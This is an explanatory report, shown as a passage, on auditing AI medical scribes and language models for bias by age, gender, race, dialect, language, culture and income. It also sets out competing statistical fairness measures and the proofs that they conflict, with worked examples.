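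Four of the six models showed a significant age gap when they answered directly, and five did when they first had to work out the likely disease, although the gaps were then smaller on average. With this reasoning step, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery 28.2% of the time for older voices and 23.7% for younger ones. The same step removed the significant gender gaps, the largest of which had been 8 to 10 percentage points, with surgery recommended more often for men. A change that fixes one bias may therefore leave another in place.

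The study can't show that the models reacted to age itself, because some of the age gap may come from misheard words. The word error rate, meaning the errors in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken, was 8.9% for the older voices and 6.1% for the young voices. Transcription errors alone could change the advice a great deal. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when it read the original text, but in 14.8% when it read transcripts made by speech recognition.

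These models were from 2024 and 2025, and several were poor at the task. One model recommended surgery for nobody and another recommended it for almost everybody, based on the same written cases. Young and Matthews' newer audit used only text, so it can't show whether the voice effect has gone.

Whether a scribe's language model can respond to how old a speaker sounds depends on the scribe's design. The model in the scribe tested with Great Ormond Street clinicians received a transcript, so it had no access to the speakers' voices. Some products may use a model that processes audio directly, so a buyer should ask the supplier which kind a product uses. A tester can then have actors of different ages read the same script, and also give the scribe a typed version if it accepts text. If the transcripts are equally accurate but the notes still differ by age, the voice becomes a more likely explanation.

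Models can also guess a person's age from a name. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared online images with US census figures. The census figures show no clear age difference between working women and men, but the images showed women as younger. Among celebrities pictured on the film website IMDb, whose real ages are public, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men on average.

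The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini to write CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 women's and 16 men's names chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the applicants it invented for women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of experience than those for men's names. A scribe could fill gaps in the same way, for example by calling a patient "retired" or "a housewife" when nobody mentioned work. A tester can look for personal details that are in the note but not in the recording, and check whether they appear more often for some groups.

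### Gaps that averages hide

Guilbeault and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to score the CVs from 1 to 100. Women scored higher than men among younger applicants but lower among older ones, and older men scored highest of all. Comparing all women with all men would mix these opposite gaps, which could partly or completely cancel out.

A scribe could look fair when checked by gender and by age separately, yet make more errors for some combinations of the two. Suppose it leaves an important symptom out of 4% of notes about younger women and older men, but 12% of notes about younger men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 8% for women, men, younger patients and older patients. Separate reports by gender and by age would show no gap, even though the scribe omits the symptom three times as often for older women as for older men.

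GPT-4o mini scored CVs that it had written itself, and it had given the men more experience, so some of the older men's advantage may reflect the content of the CVs rather than the names on them. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model dates from 2024, and Gao and colleagues' later audit doesn't settle whether the pattern persists, because it covered only entry-level jobs and did not compare applicants of different ages.

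Subgroup results can also look more dramatic than they are. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, had Llama-3-8B, now an old model, write 42,000 pieces of medical advice for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The largest gaps in reading difficulty were about twice as big when they split patients by both sex and ethnicity as when they split them by ethnicity alone. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because an ethnic group's average lies between the averages of the men, women and intersex people in it, so the widest gap between subgroups can't be smaller than the widest gap between whole groups. It is better to name the important subgroups before the test, such as older women who need an interpreter, and then check whether the gap reappears in new cases.

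### When the same answer would be wrong

If a tester expects identical answers for everyone, some correct answers will look like bias. A 30-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test before a scan. It would be dangerous to leave the test out of her advice so that it matched the advice given to a man.

Sex also affects how common many diseases are. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a test in which seven older models generated records of patients with 20 diseases. The researchers compared the share of women and men in these records with the real share for each disease, not with an even split. Llama 2's records had the wrong balance for 18 of the 20 diseases. The two exceptions were prostate cancer and preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, which each affect only one sex.

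Age is more difficult because it is often a proxy for something else, such as frailty. Surgeons may worry about operating on an 80-year-old because many people of that age are frail, but some are fitter than patients of 60. A tester can include the relevant health facts in the test case. If an 80-year-old and a 60-year-old both walk two miles a day and have healthy hearts and kidneys, and the model recommends surgery only for the younger one, a clinician should ask what age adds to those facts.

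Race needs the most care, because real differences between groups can lead a model to wrong conclusions about individuals. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, questions such as which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to develop obesity. Each question said that the children were alike except for one characteristic, such as race. Most models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White child on most of the topics tested.

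Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so a model would be correct to report this if asked about national rates. But this question ruled out differences in family income, food and neighbourhood, which help to explain those rates. Its wording may also have led the models to pick a child. A fairer version would offer "no difference" as an answer.

Ignoring ethnicity can be a mistake too. Wang and colleagues note that the body mass index thresholds used for Asian people differ from Western norms, so the same advice about weight could be wrong for some patients. They also cite research showing that earlier models repeated disproved claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds. When race changes a model's answer, a clinician needs to check whether good evidence supports that change.

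If race may matter medically in a case, researchers can repeat the analysis without that case. Young and Matthews included a patient with sickle cell disease, which in the United States is strongly associated with Black patients. When they repeated the first study's analysis without that case, their conclusions stayed the same.

A scribe's main job is to record what people said, so there are fewer good reasons for it to treat patients differently than there are for a medical adviser. If two consultations contain the same words, the notes should match except for details such as age and pronouns. Some GPs also get suggested diagnoses from their scribes, and testers should assess these separately because they may differ for good medical reasons. Each case should also make sense for both patients, since using a woman's name in a consultation about an enlarged prostate only tests how the scribe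 handles an implausible case. Clinicians should write down which differences they expect before they see any notes, because they could easily think of a medical reason for a difference afterwards.

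## Choosing what to look for: language, culture and income

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* that most audits of medical AI have looked at race, ethnicity and sex. Language, culture and income get less attention, even though a scribe receives clues to all three in a patient's dialect, the way she describes her illness and her remark that she is making the tablets last until payday.

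### How well models work in different languages

Language models learn mainly from text in English and a few other widely written languages. Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text exists in it, even if millions of people speak it. Models tend to do worse in these languages, but how much worse depends heavily on the model and the task.

*DeepSEA* (2026) tests AI models in Southeast Asian languages. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5 on science questions in English and 86.1 in low-resource languages. The gap was larger on questions about a passage of text, where it scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. A scribe's job is closer to this second task because a scribe also works from what somebody else said. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had much larger drops in low-resource languages.

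Medical questions show a similar split. For *HealMed* (2026), 23 doctors and other medical experts helped prepare 1,000 test items in each of nine languages. The researchers tested 14 models on the multiple-choice questions and the items on whether one medical statement followed from another. On average, accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. For the five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their average in the six better-resourced languages.

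A model's overall score is a poor predictor of its language gap. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged 65.0% and 65.3% across the nine languages, but Qwen's gap was 26.8 points and Gemma's was 9.7. Three models built for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so a supplier can't cite medical training as proof that its model works in Zulu. Results also vary among languages labelled "low-resource". Thai is one of them, but models lost only 5.9 points in it, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese.

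Ten of the models also wrote answers in their own words, which is more like drafting a note. Another language model graded the answers and found problems with medical terms in 64.2% of those in Zulu. In 30.9% of the Zulu answers, the answering model used the wrong language or mixed languages.

A poorly translated test can create or hide a gap between languages. HealMed compared machine-translated items with versions that bilingual experts had corrected. In Zulu, the corrections changed accuracy on a set of questions by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. A hospital that translates an English test script should therefore have a clinician who speaks the target language check the translation before the test is run.

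These gaps are also changing quickly. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had less room to improve.

The results suggest that a good current model would probably handle the Spanish of the woman with dizziness if it had an accurate transcript. The greater risks for her may be errors in recognizing speech and in identifying whether she or her daughter is speaking. A Zulu speaker whose clinic uses an older open-weight model could also face serious problems when the model drafts the note.

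### Why some languages cost more to process

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, which developers build from a large sample of text. Strings of letters that appear often in the sample become single tokens, so a common English word usually needs only one. A word from a language that rarely appears in the sample may break into many tokens.

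Suppliers of language models usually charge by the token, so the same sentence can cost more in one language than in another. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) measured the difference by counting tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has official or carefully reviewed versions in many languages. A language's token ratio is its token count divided by the count for English.

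Suppose a consultation takes 2,000 tokens in English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) lists GPT-4o's price as $2.50 per million input tokens. The table combines that price with Câmara's ratios for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

| Language | Token ratio | Tokens per consultation | Cost of 1,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 2,000 | $5.00 |
| Spanish | 1.23 | 2,460 | $6.15 |
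| Bengali | 1.69 | 3,380 | $8.45 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 6,280 | $15.70 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 13,520 | $33.80 |

The ratios vary with the text. Roy and colleagues found a ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba in programming lessons, which kept some technical terms in English. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a ratio of 7.4 for Amharic, using a different collection of texts and the same tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses. An unfamiliar alphabet only partly explains the ratios. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but its accents and dots under letters can split words into more tokens.

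The extra cost for one consultation is less than three cents, even in Amharic. The number of tokens matters more when a model has to handle a lot of text, because every model has a limit on how much it can process at once. A model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can take in only about as much Amharic as would fill 19,000 tokens in English. A single consultation would still fit easily, but years of earlier notes in Amharic might not. Text that uses more tokens also takes longer to generate.

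Roy and colleagues point out that a high token ratio doesn't prove that a model will write a worse note. A tester can use the ratio to anticipate costs and delays, but has to check the notes for bias.

### Dialect and accent

Models can also treat speakers of the same language differently depending on their dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment that linguists use with human listeners, who hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. The researchers gave models written text in African American English or Standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked about the person who had said it. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

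The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The three oldest models linked African American English most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in an imagined murder trial, sentenced them to death more often. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives were all positive. Training on human ratings apparently changed the models' answers about race without removing their bias against the dialect.

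Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general tendency to mark down any text that departs from standard English could not adequately explain their results.

The pattern persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to call its writer hireable, by an average of 31 points. But in a separate test that changed only the name, the same models rated people with Black-sounding names as more hireable, by 3 points. An investigator who changed only names would have missed the bias against the dialect.

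The gap in professionalism is hard to interpret because "ain't" and some of the other wording are informal in many varieties of English. Informality is a weaker explanation for why 16 of the 19 models also rated the writers as less intelligent. Törnberg built the texts by systematically adding features of the dialect, so natural speech with fewer of those features might produce smaller gaps.

The way a tester presents the texts can also change the result. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps in ratings between the two versions were larger when a model saw them together than when it rated each separately. A scribe usually writes one note at a time, so separate ratings are closer to its work. Side-by-side ratings are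 more relevant to software that ranks patients, for example for a waiting list.

Researchers have also begun to study whether the prejudice concerns race or a dialect's low social standing. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji had ten open-weight models judge would-be tenants, neighbours and roommates. Each of 260 groups of sentences expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Comparing the two Nigerian varieties helps separate the effects of race and prestige, because Black speakers use both but Pidgin has less prestige. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

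Dialect can also make a model get the facts wrong. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in other varieties of English and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. In several dialects, three features of grammar, including "y'all" and leaving out "is" or "are", explained most of the loss. A patient who says "my chest be hurting" in African American English means that it hurts regularly. A note that she has chest pain now would be wrong and could change how urgently a doctor acts. Speakers of the dialect should help write test scripts, so that testers know what each sentence means before they read the notes.

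Accents are another possible source of bias. They can cause transcription errors, and a model that takes in audio directly may also respond to the accent itself. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), three such models gave advice to speakers with six accents. When a judge compared the answers two at a time for helpfulness, answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of their comparisons and lost overall to those for every other accent. But 88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties, so a tester who checked only for rude or condescending wording would have found almost nothing.

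### Culture

Culture can affect who takes part in a medical decision, what people consider polite and how they describe distress. Researchers often study cultural bias by asking models questions from international surveys, such as the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion and authority. They turn each answer into a number and calculate how far the model's answers are from each country's average.

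Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much say parents should have in their adult children's decisions. The average is 3 in one country and 8 in another, and a model's answer is 4. That answer is one point from the first country's average and four from the second's. Researchers can combine these distances over many questions to estimate which country's answers the model's answers most resemble.

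Câmara cites research which found that models tend to express the opinions of the populations that dominate their training data. He argues that a "national" model keeps many of these cultural defaults if its developers start with a foreign model and add a little local data. He may be right, but he did not measure cultural defaults, and he founded a company that develops competing models.

Survey answers are a weak guide to how a model will behave in a real task. A model's answer can depend on the wording of the question or the choices on offer, and a national average hides disagreement between people in the same country. In the dialect experiments, GPT-4 described African Americans positively when researchers asked about them, but judged speakers of African American English harshly. A model could similarly choose the "right" survey answer about family and still write a misleading note about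 a family.

For example, a man might tell a surgeon, "We have decided that Mother won't have the operation." In some families, relatives normally make such decisions together, and the patient may prefer this. If the scribe writes "patient declines surgery", it attributes to her a decision she hasn't voiced. If it writes "son refuses surgery on patient's behalf", the next doctor may see him as an obstacle. A better note would record that the son reported a family decision and that the patient had not given her own view, so the surgeon would know to ask her.

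Polite speech can cause similar mistakes. A patient who says "if the doctor thinks so" may be agreeing or may be too polite to refuse. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, warn that speech recognition can remove honorifics and other signs of politeness as if they were noise. Their paper is an argument without new measurements, so it can't show how often this happens. But it gives testers a reason to check whether such words appear in the transcript before they attribute a misleading note to the language model.

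General medical tests are unlikely to reveal these problems. *HealMed* found that fewer than 3% of answers in any language group gave advice unsuitable for the patient's population, but its questions were translated from English, so few are likely to have depended on local customs. A hospital can learn more from a small set of consultations that its own patients and interpreters help to write. The writers might include a patient who describes grief as a weight on her chest, and agree beforehand that the note should quote her words and record any questions the doctor asked about her heart.

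### Income

A scribe can infer a patient's income from a job, an address or a mention of a food bank. Doctors sometimes need this information, since a patient who can't afford a drug may need a cheaper one. It becomes a source of bias if it changes how the scribe interprets the patient's symptoms.

Omar and colleagues, who also wrote the review of 24 bias studies, tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They took 1,000 emergency cases and gave each one 32 sets of labels for characteristics such as income, housing, race and sexuality, keeping the clinical details the same. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

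According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. The models were also more likely to send patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these patterns, which were consistent across all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

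With so many outputs, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so a hospital can't tell from significance alone whether the difference in imaging would matter to patients. More tests aren't always better, because an unnecessary scan can expose a wealthy patient to radiation or lead to treatment for something harmless. But a poorer patient who doesn't get a scan may have a serious illness that nobody finds.

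*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports on 136,000 responses that ten models produced about patients with digestive problems. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.82), and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of the comparison group, they would do so for about 27% of low-income patients. Poverty can harm people's mental health, so some doctors might defend asking low-income patients about it. But the recommendation could do harm if it led a doctor to attribute a patient's stomach pain to stress and delay other tests.

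Long written outputs need a different kind of measurement. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for one scenario, in which a heart patient insulted a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They used 96 combinations of sex, age, income, education and residence, and ran each one 100 times to allow for random variation. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings, such as a quieter room. Plans for patients with less education were 10% more likely to suggest family support.

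These gaps are small, and they come from an older model and a single scenario. It is also unclear whether they made the care worse. Experienced nurses rated the quality of 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. After adjustment for other characteristics, plans for city residents scored 0.22 points higher for completeness than plans for rural residents, but 0.09 points lower for safety. People testing a scribe can likewise count what each note contains, then ask clinicians whether the differences matter.

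Models may also invent a link between income and illness. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models wrote clinical cases for teaching and often exaggerated or even reversed the known relationship between a disease and patients' income or education. A scribe should be less prone to inventing such details, but a tester can check for them by having a cleaner and a lawyer each say they missed the same tablets for the same reason. If only the cleaner's note calls the patient "non-compliant", or includes money troubles nobody mentioned, the scribe may be relying on a stereotype.

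### Unequal access to tools

Poorer patients may also go to clinics with weaker scribes or none, though the evidence for this is thin. Better-funded US hospitals have adopted scribes at a higher rate, which is consistent with this but doesn't show how well the scribes worked. Patients at a hospital without a scribe may have a doctor who spends more of the visit typing, but they also avoid the scribe's mistakes.

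The language tests suggest that the clinics with the least money could end up with the models that work worst for their patients. A clinic that can't pay for a commercial service, or has an unreliable internet connection, might run an open-weight model on its own computers. In *HealMed*, no open-weight or specialised medical model averaged more than 60.0% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while every commercial model averaged at least 79.0%. Two open-weight models that Roy and colleagues tested also used about 4.5 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, compared with 1.56 times for GPT-4o.

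This is an inference from tests of models, and confirming it would take a survey of the tools clinics use. Most of the open-weight models in these tests were at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. A buyer can still ask whether a supplier's cheaper plan uses a smaller model, and test that plan in the languages their patients speak.

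## Choosing a measure of fairness

Once testers know which groups to compare, they must decide what should be equal between them. Researchers developed most of the standard measures of fairness for software that makes yes-or-no decisions, so the differences between the measures are easiest to see in that kind of software.

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to flag patients who need follow-up. There are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 400 patients in group A and 200 in group B need follow-up. These shares, 40% and 20%, are called the base rates. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the patients who need follow-up and 10% of those who don't.

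| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | patients flagged ÷ all patients | 380 ÷ 1,000 = 38% | 240 ÷ 1,000 = 24% |
| Missed-case rate | patients in need without a flag ÷ all patients in need | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | patients with a needless flag ÷ all patients not in need | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| Share of flags that are right | patients in need with a flag ÷ all patients flagged | 320 ÷ 380 = 84% | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% |

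Both error rates are the same for the two groups, so the tool is fair by those measures. But it flags a much larger share of group A, and a flag in group B is about twice as likely to be wrong.

### Selection rates, error rates and the meaning of a score

Selection rates are the simplest to compare because nobody has to find out who needed follow-up. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers them well suited to jobs and university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. The four-fifths rule in US hiring is based on selection rates. In medicine they can mislead, because some groups are more ill than others. A perfect follow-up tool would flag 400 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and would fail a test of equal selection rates. To match the 380 patients it flags in group A, the actual tool would have to flag 140 more in group B, of whom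 at most 40 would need follow-up.

Comparing error rates means comparing patients with the same needs. If the missed-case rates are equal, the tool is equally likely to find a patient who needs follow-up whichever group she belongs to. But somebody has to establish who needed follow-up, including among the 1,380 patients the tool didn't flag.

Error rates also depend on how many borderline cases a group contains. Even an excellent doctor will make more mistakes in a group with many borderline patients than in one where most are clearly ill or clearly well. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) warn that forcing the rates to match in such cases can mean misclassifying people on purpose, which may harm both groups.

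Many tools give a score instead of a flag. A score is calibrated if it means what it says in every group. Among patients with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% need follow-up in group A and 30% in group B. For every score *s*:

P(need | score = *s*, group A) = P(need | score = *s*, group B) = *s*

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among patients with". A doctor can interpret a calibrated score without knowing the patient's group. For a yes-or-no tool, the nearest equivalent to calibration is the share of flags that are correct.

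Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates default risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If minority and other applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. A hospital could accidentally do something similar with a tool that relies heavily on postcodes.

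Error rates and calibration also depend on an accurate record of who needed help. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care looked fair when judged by spending but not by illness. If the hospital counts only patients with a diagnosis as "in need", and people in group B see doctors less often, the true number of people in group B who need help may be well above 200. Every figure in the table except the selection rates would then be unreliable.

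### The same patient in a different group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a measure that applies to individuals. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In simplified notation:

P(Ŷ(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(Ŷ(*b*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

Ŷ(*a*) is the tool's output for a person with characteristics *x* in her actual group, *a*, and Ŷ(*b*) is what its output would have been if she had belonged to group *b*. Each possible output *y* must have the same probability in both cases.

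It is hard to decide what else about her would have been different if she had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues require a causal model, which specifies which characteristics affect which others. Changing her group in the model also changes the characteristics it affects and leaves everything else the same.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. People of one race also drive red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. The insurer overcharges them even though it never asks about race. In a simple version of this example, adding race to the insurer's model removes the unfairness, because the model can then account for the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

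*Counterfactual Fairness* has critics too. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody has to choose which imagined world to compare with the real one. A patient born into another ethnic group might have had a different job, district and doctor. People who disagree about which of these would have changed can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same tool is fair.

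A counterfactual test avoids most of this difficulty by changing only the stated group, name or voice. If the follow-up tool uses postcodes but not ethnicity, it passes, because changing only the ethnicity doesn't affect its output. It could still fail Kusner's measure in a city with segregated housing, where a patient's postcode might have been different if their ethnicity had been.

Identical output can also be wrong when a difference between groups matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise such differences. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising them.

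### Why the measures conflict

The follow-up tool's error rates are equal, but its flags are more reliable in group A. Chouldechova showed that this is a matter of arithmetic. In any group:

false-alarm rate = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *v*) ÷ *v*) × (1 − *m*)

Here *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flags that are right and *m* is the missed-case rate. The formula gives (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.158 ÷ 0.842) × 0.8 = 10% for group A and (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.333 ÷ 0.667) × 0.8 = 10% for group B.

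If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false-alarm rates must differ. Suppose developers improve the tool for group B so that 84% of its flags are right, and it still finds 160 of the 200 patients who need follow-up. It can then wrongly flag only 30 of the other 800, a false-alarm rate of 3.75%, compared with 10% in group A. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would need about 427 correct flags to reach 84%, but the group has only 200 patients who need follow-up.

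The conflict arises whenever the base rates differ and the tool makes both correct and incorrect flags. It doesn't arise with a perfect tool, or with one that misses 20% of the patients in need in each group but never raises a false alarm, because all of the flags are correct.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of people in need is the same in both groups, and the average score of people not in need is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

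To see the conflict, suppose the follow-up tool gives calibrated scores instead of flags, so that each score equals the share of patients with that score who need follow-up. In group A, the patients it would have flagged score 0.84 and the rest score 0.13. In group B, the scores are 0.67 and 0.05. Patients who need follow-up then have an average score of 0.70 in group A but only 0.54 in group B.

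A better score can't remove the conflict unless it is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a general proof, which is short for this example. A calibrated score must average 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B, their base rates. Suppose that in both groups the average score is *x* for patients in need and *y* for the others. Then 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.4, and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *x* − *y* = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, *x* must be 1 and *y* must be 0, so every prediction is perfect.

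The result applies to human judgement as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A hospital whose groups have base rates of 20% and 21% can therefore come much closer to meeting all three than one whose groups have base rates of 20% and 40%.

Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy, at every cut-off, at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning across groups. They also prove that no finite list of checks can certify a system as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a difference. Many of those differences won't matter to any patient, though, so it makes sense to choose measures by the harm they would detect.

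### Which measure should take priority?

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, which developed the software, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so ratings that were equally reliable for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

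Corbett-Davies and Goel would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. People with the same risk get the same decision, even if error rates differ between groups. This can require taking a person's group into account when estimating risk. Women are less likely than men with similar criminal records to commit violent crimes later, so a score that leaves out gender can overstate women's risk.

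In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines giving people coins labelled with their true chance of landing heads, then assigning the people at random to two rooms. A predictor sees the labels and predicts heads for every coin labelled above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels, half the coins in each room come up heads. The predictor misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B, and it wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the tails in room A and 40% in room B.

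The predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal error rates. Of the 11 measures he considers, the example rules out all except calibration as requirements. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas predictions about a person usually rely on data about other people who resemble her. They consider this difference morally relevant, so other measures may still be necessary when software makes predictions about people. Their reply weakens Hedden's conclusion but doesn't show which measures are necessary. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, which is enough reason for a hospital to investigate them.

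A more practical approach is to ask which mistake does the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal missed-case rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-alarm rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. By this reasoning, the follow-up tool's results are acceptable if a needless flag means only a short appointment. If a flag led straight to surgery, the hospital should worry much more that one in three flags in group B is wrong.

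Another view is that fairness requires equal treatment but not equal outcomes. In the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump wrote that US law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". The order aims to end, as far as possible, liability for neutral-looking practices that affect groups differently. Trump argued that such liability pushes organisations to balance their results by race.

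A reply called *Trump's Executive Order* says the law never demanded equal outcomes. A challenger has to show a substantial difference in outcomes, and an organisation can defend a practice it needs unless a less discriminatory one would also work. Quotas also make no sense where people aren't competing for places, as when software predicts patients' cancer risk. Burrows (2026), a former head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that hiring software should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

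The order's argument is a reasonable objection to equal selection rates, which can require a tool to ignore real differences in need, but it is a poor guide to finding faults in a scribe. A scribe formally treats everyone alike because it runs the same software on every recording, but it may still leave out more of what some patients say than of what others say. Those patients get worse service, and testers can find this only by comparing results.

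### Measures for a scribe

A scribe writes a note instead of making a yes-or-no decision, so these measures have to be adapted. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that a general-purpose language model can't strictly satisfy them across all its uses. A scribe has a narrower task, and testers can check its notes against a recording, treating omissions as missed cases and invented content as false alarms.

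The conflict between measures is also less severe for a scribe. The follow-up tool has to make an uncertain prediction, but a scribe's recording usually contains what the note should say, so better software could reduce every kind of error. Until then, base rates still matter. Suppose a scribe correctly records 95% of smokers as smokers and wrongly records 1% of non-smokers as smokers. Entries saying "smoker" would be right 98% of the time in a group where 30% of patients smoke, but only 83% of the time in a group where 5% do.

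Five measures cover most of what could go wrong in a note. Word error rate covers the transcript and needs a separate test.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Omissions | relevant facts missing from the note ÷ relevant facts stated in the consultation |
| Invented content | invented statements ÷ notes |
| Serious errors | errors that could change a patient's care ÷ consultations |
| Correction time | minutes a clinician needs to correct the drafts ÷ consultations |
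| Wording | notes with judgemental phrases that the recording does not support ÷ notes |

Which group appears worse off can depend on whether testers count omissions per note or per fact stated. Suppose English-speaking patients state 20 relevant facts in an average consultation, and the scribe omits two. Patients with an interpreter have time to state only ten, and the scribe omits 1.5. The second group has fewer omissions per note, but the scribe omits 15% of the facts they state, compared with 10% for English speakers. The shorter consultations may also be a problem, but the percentage of stated facts omitted doesn't measure it.

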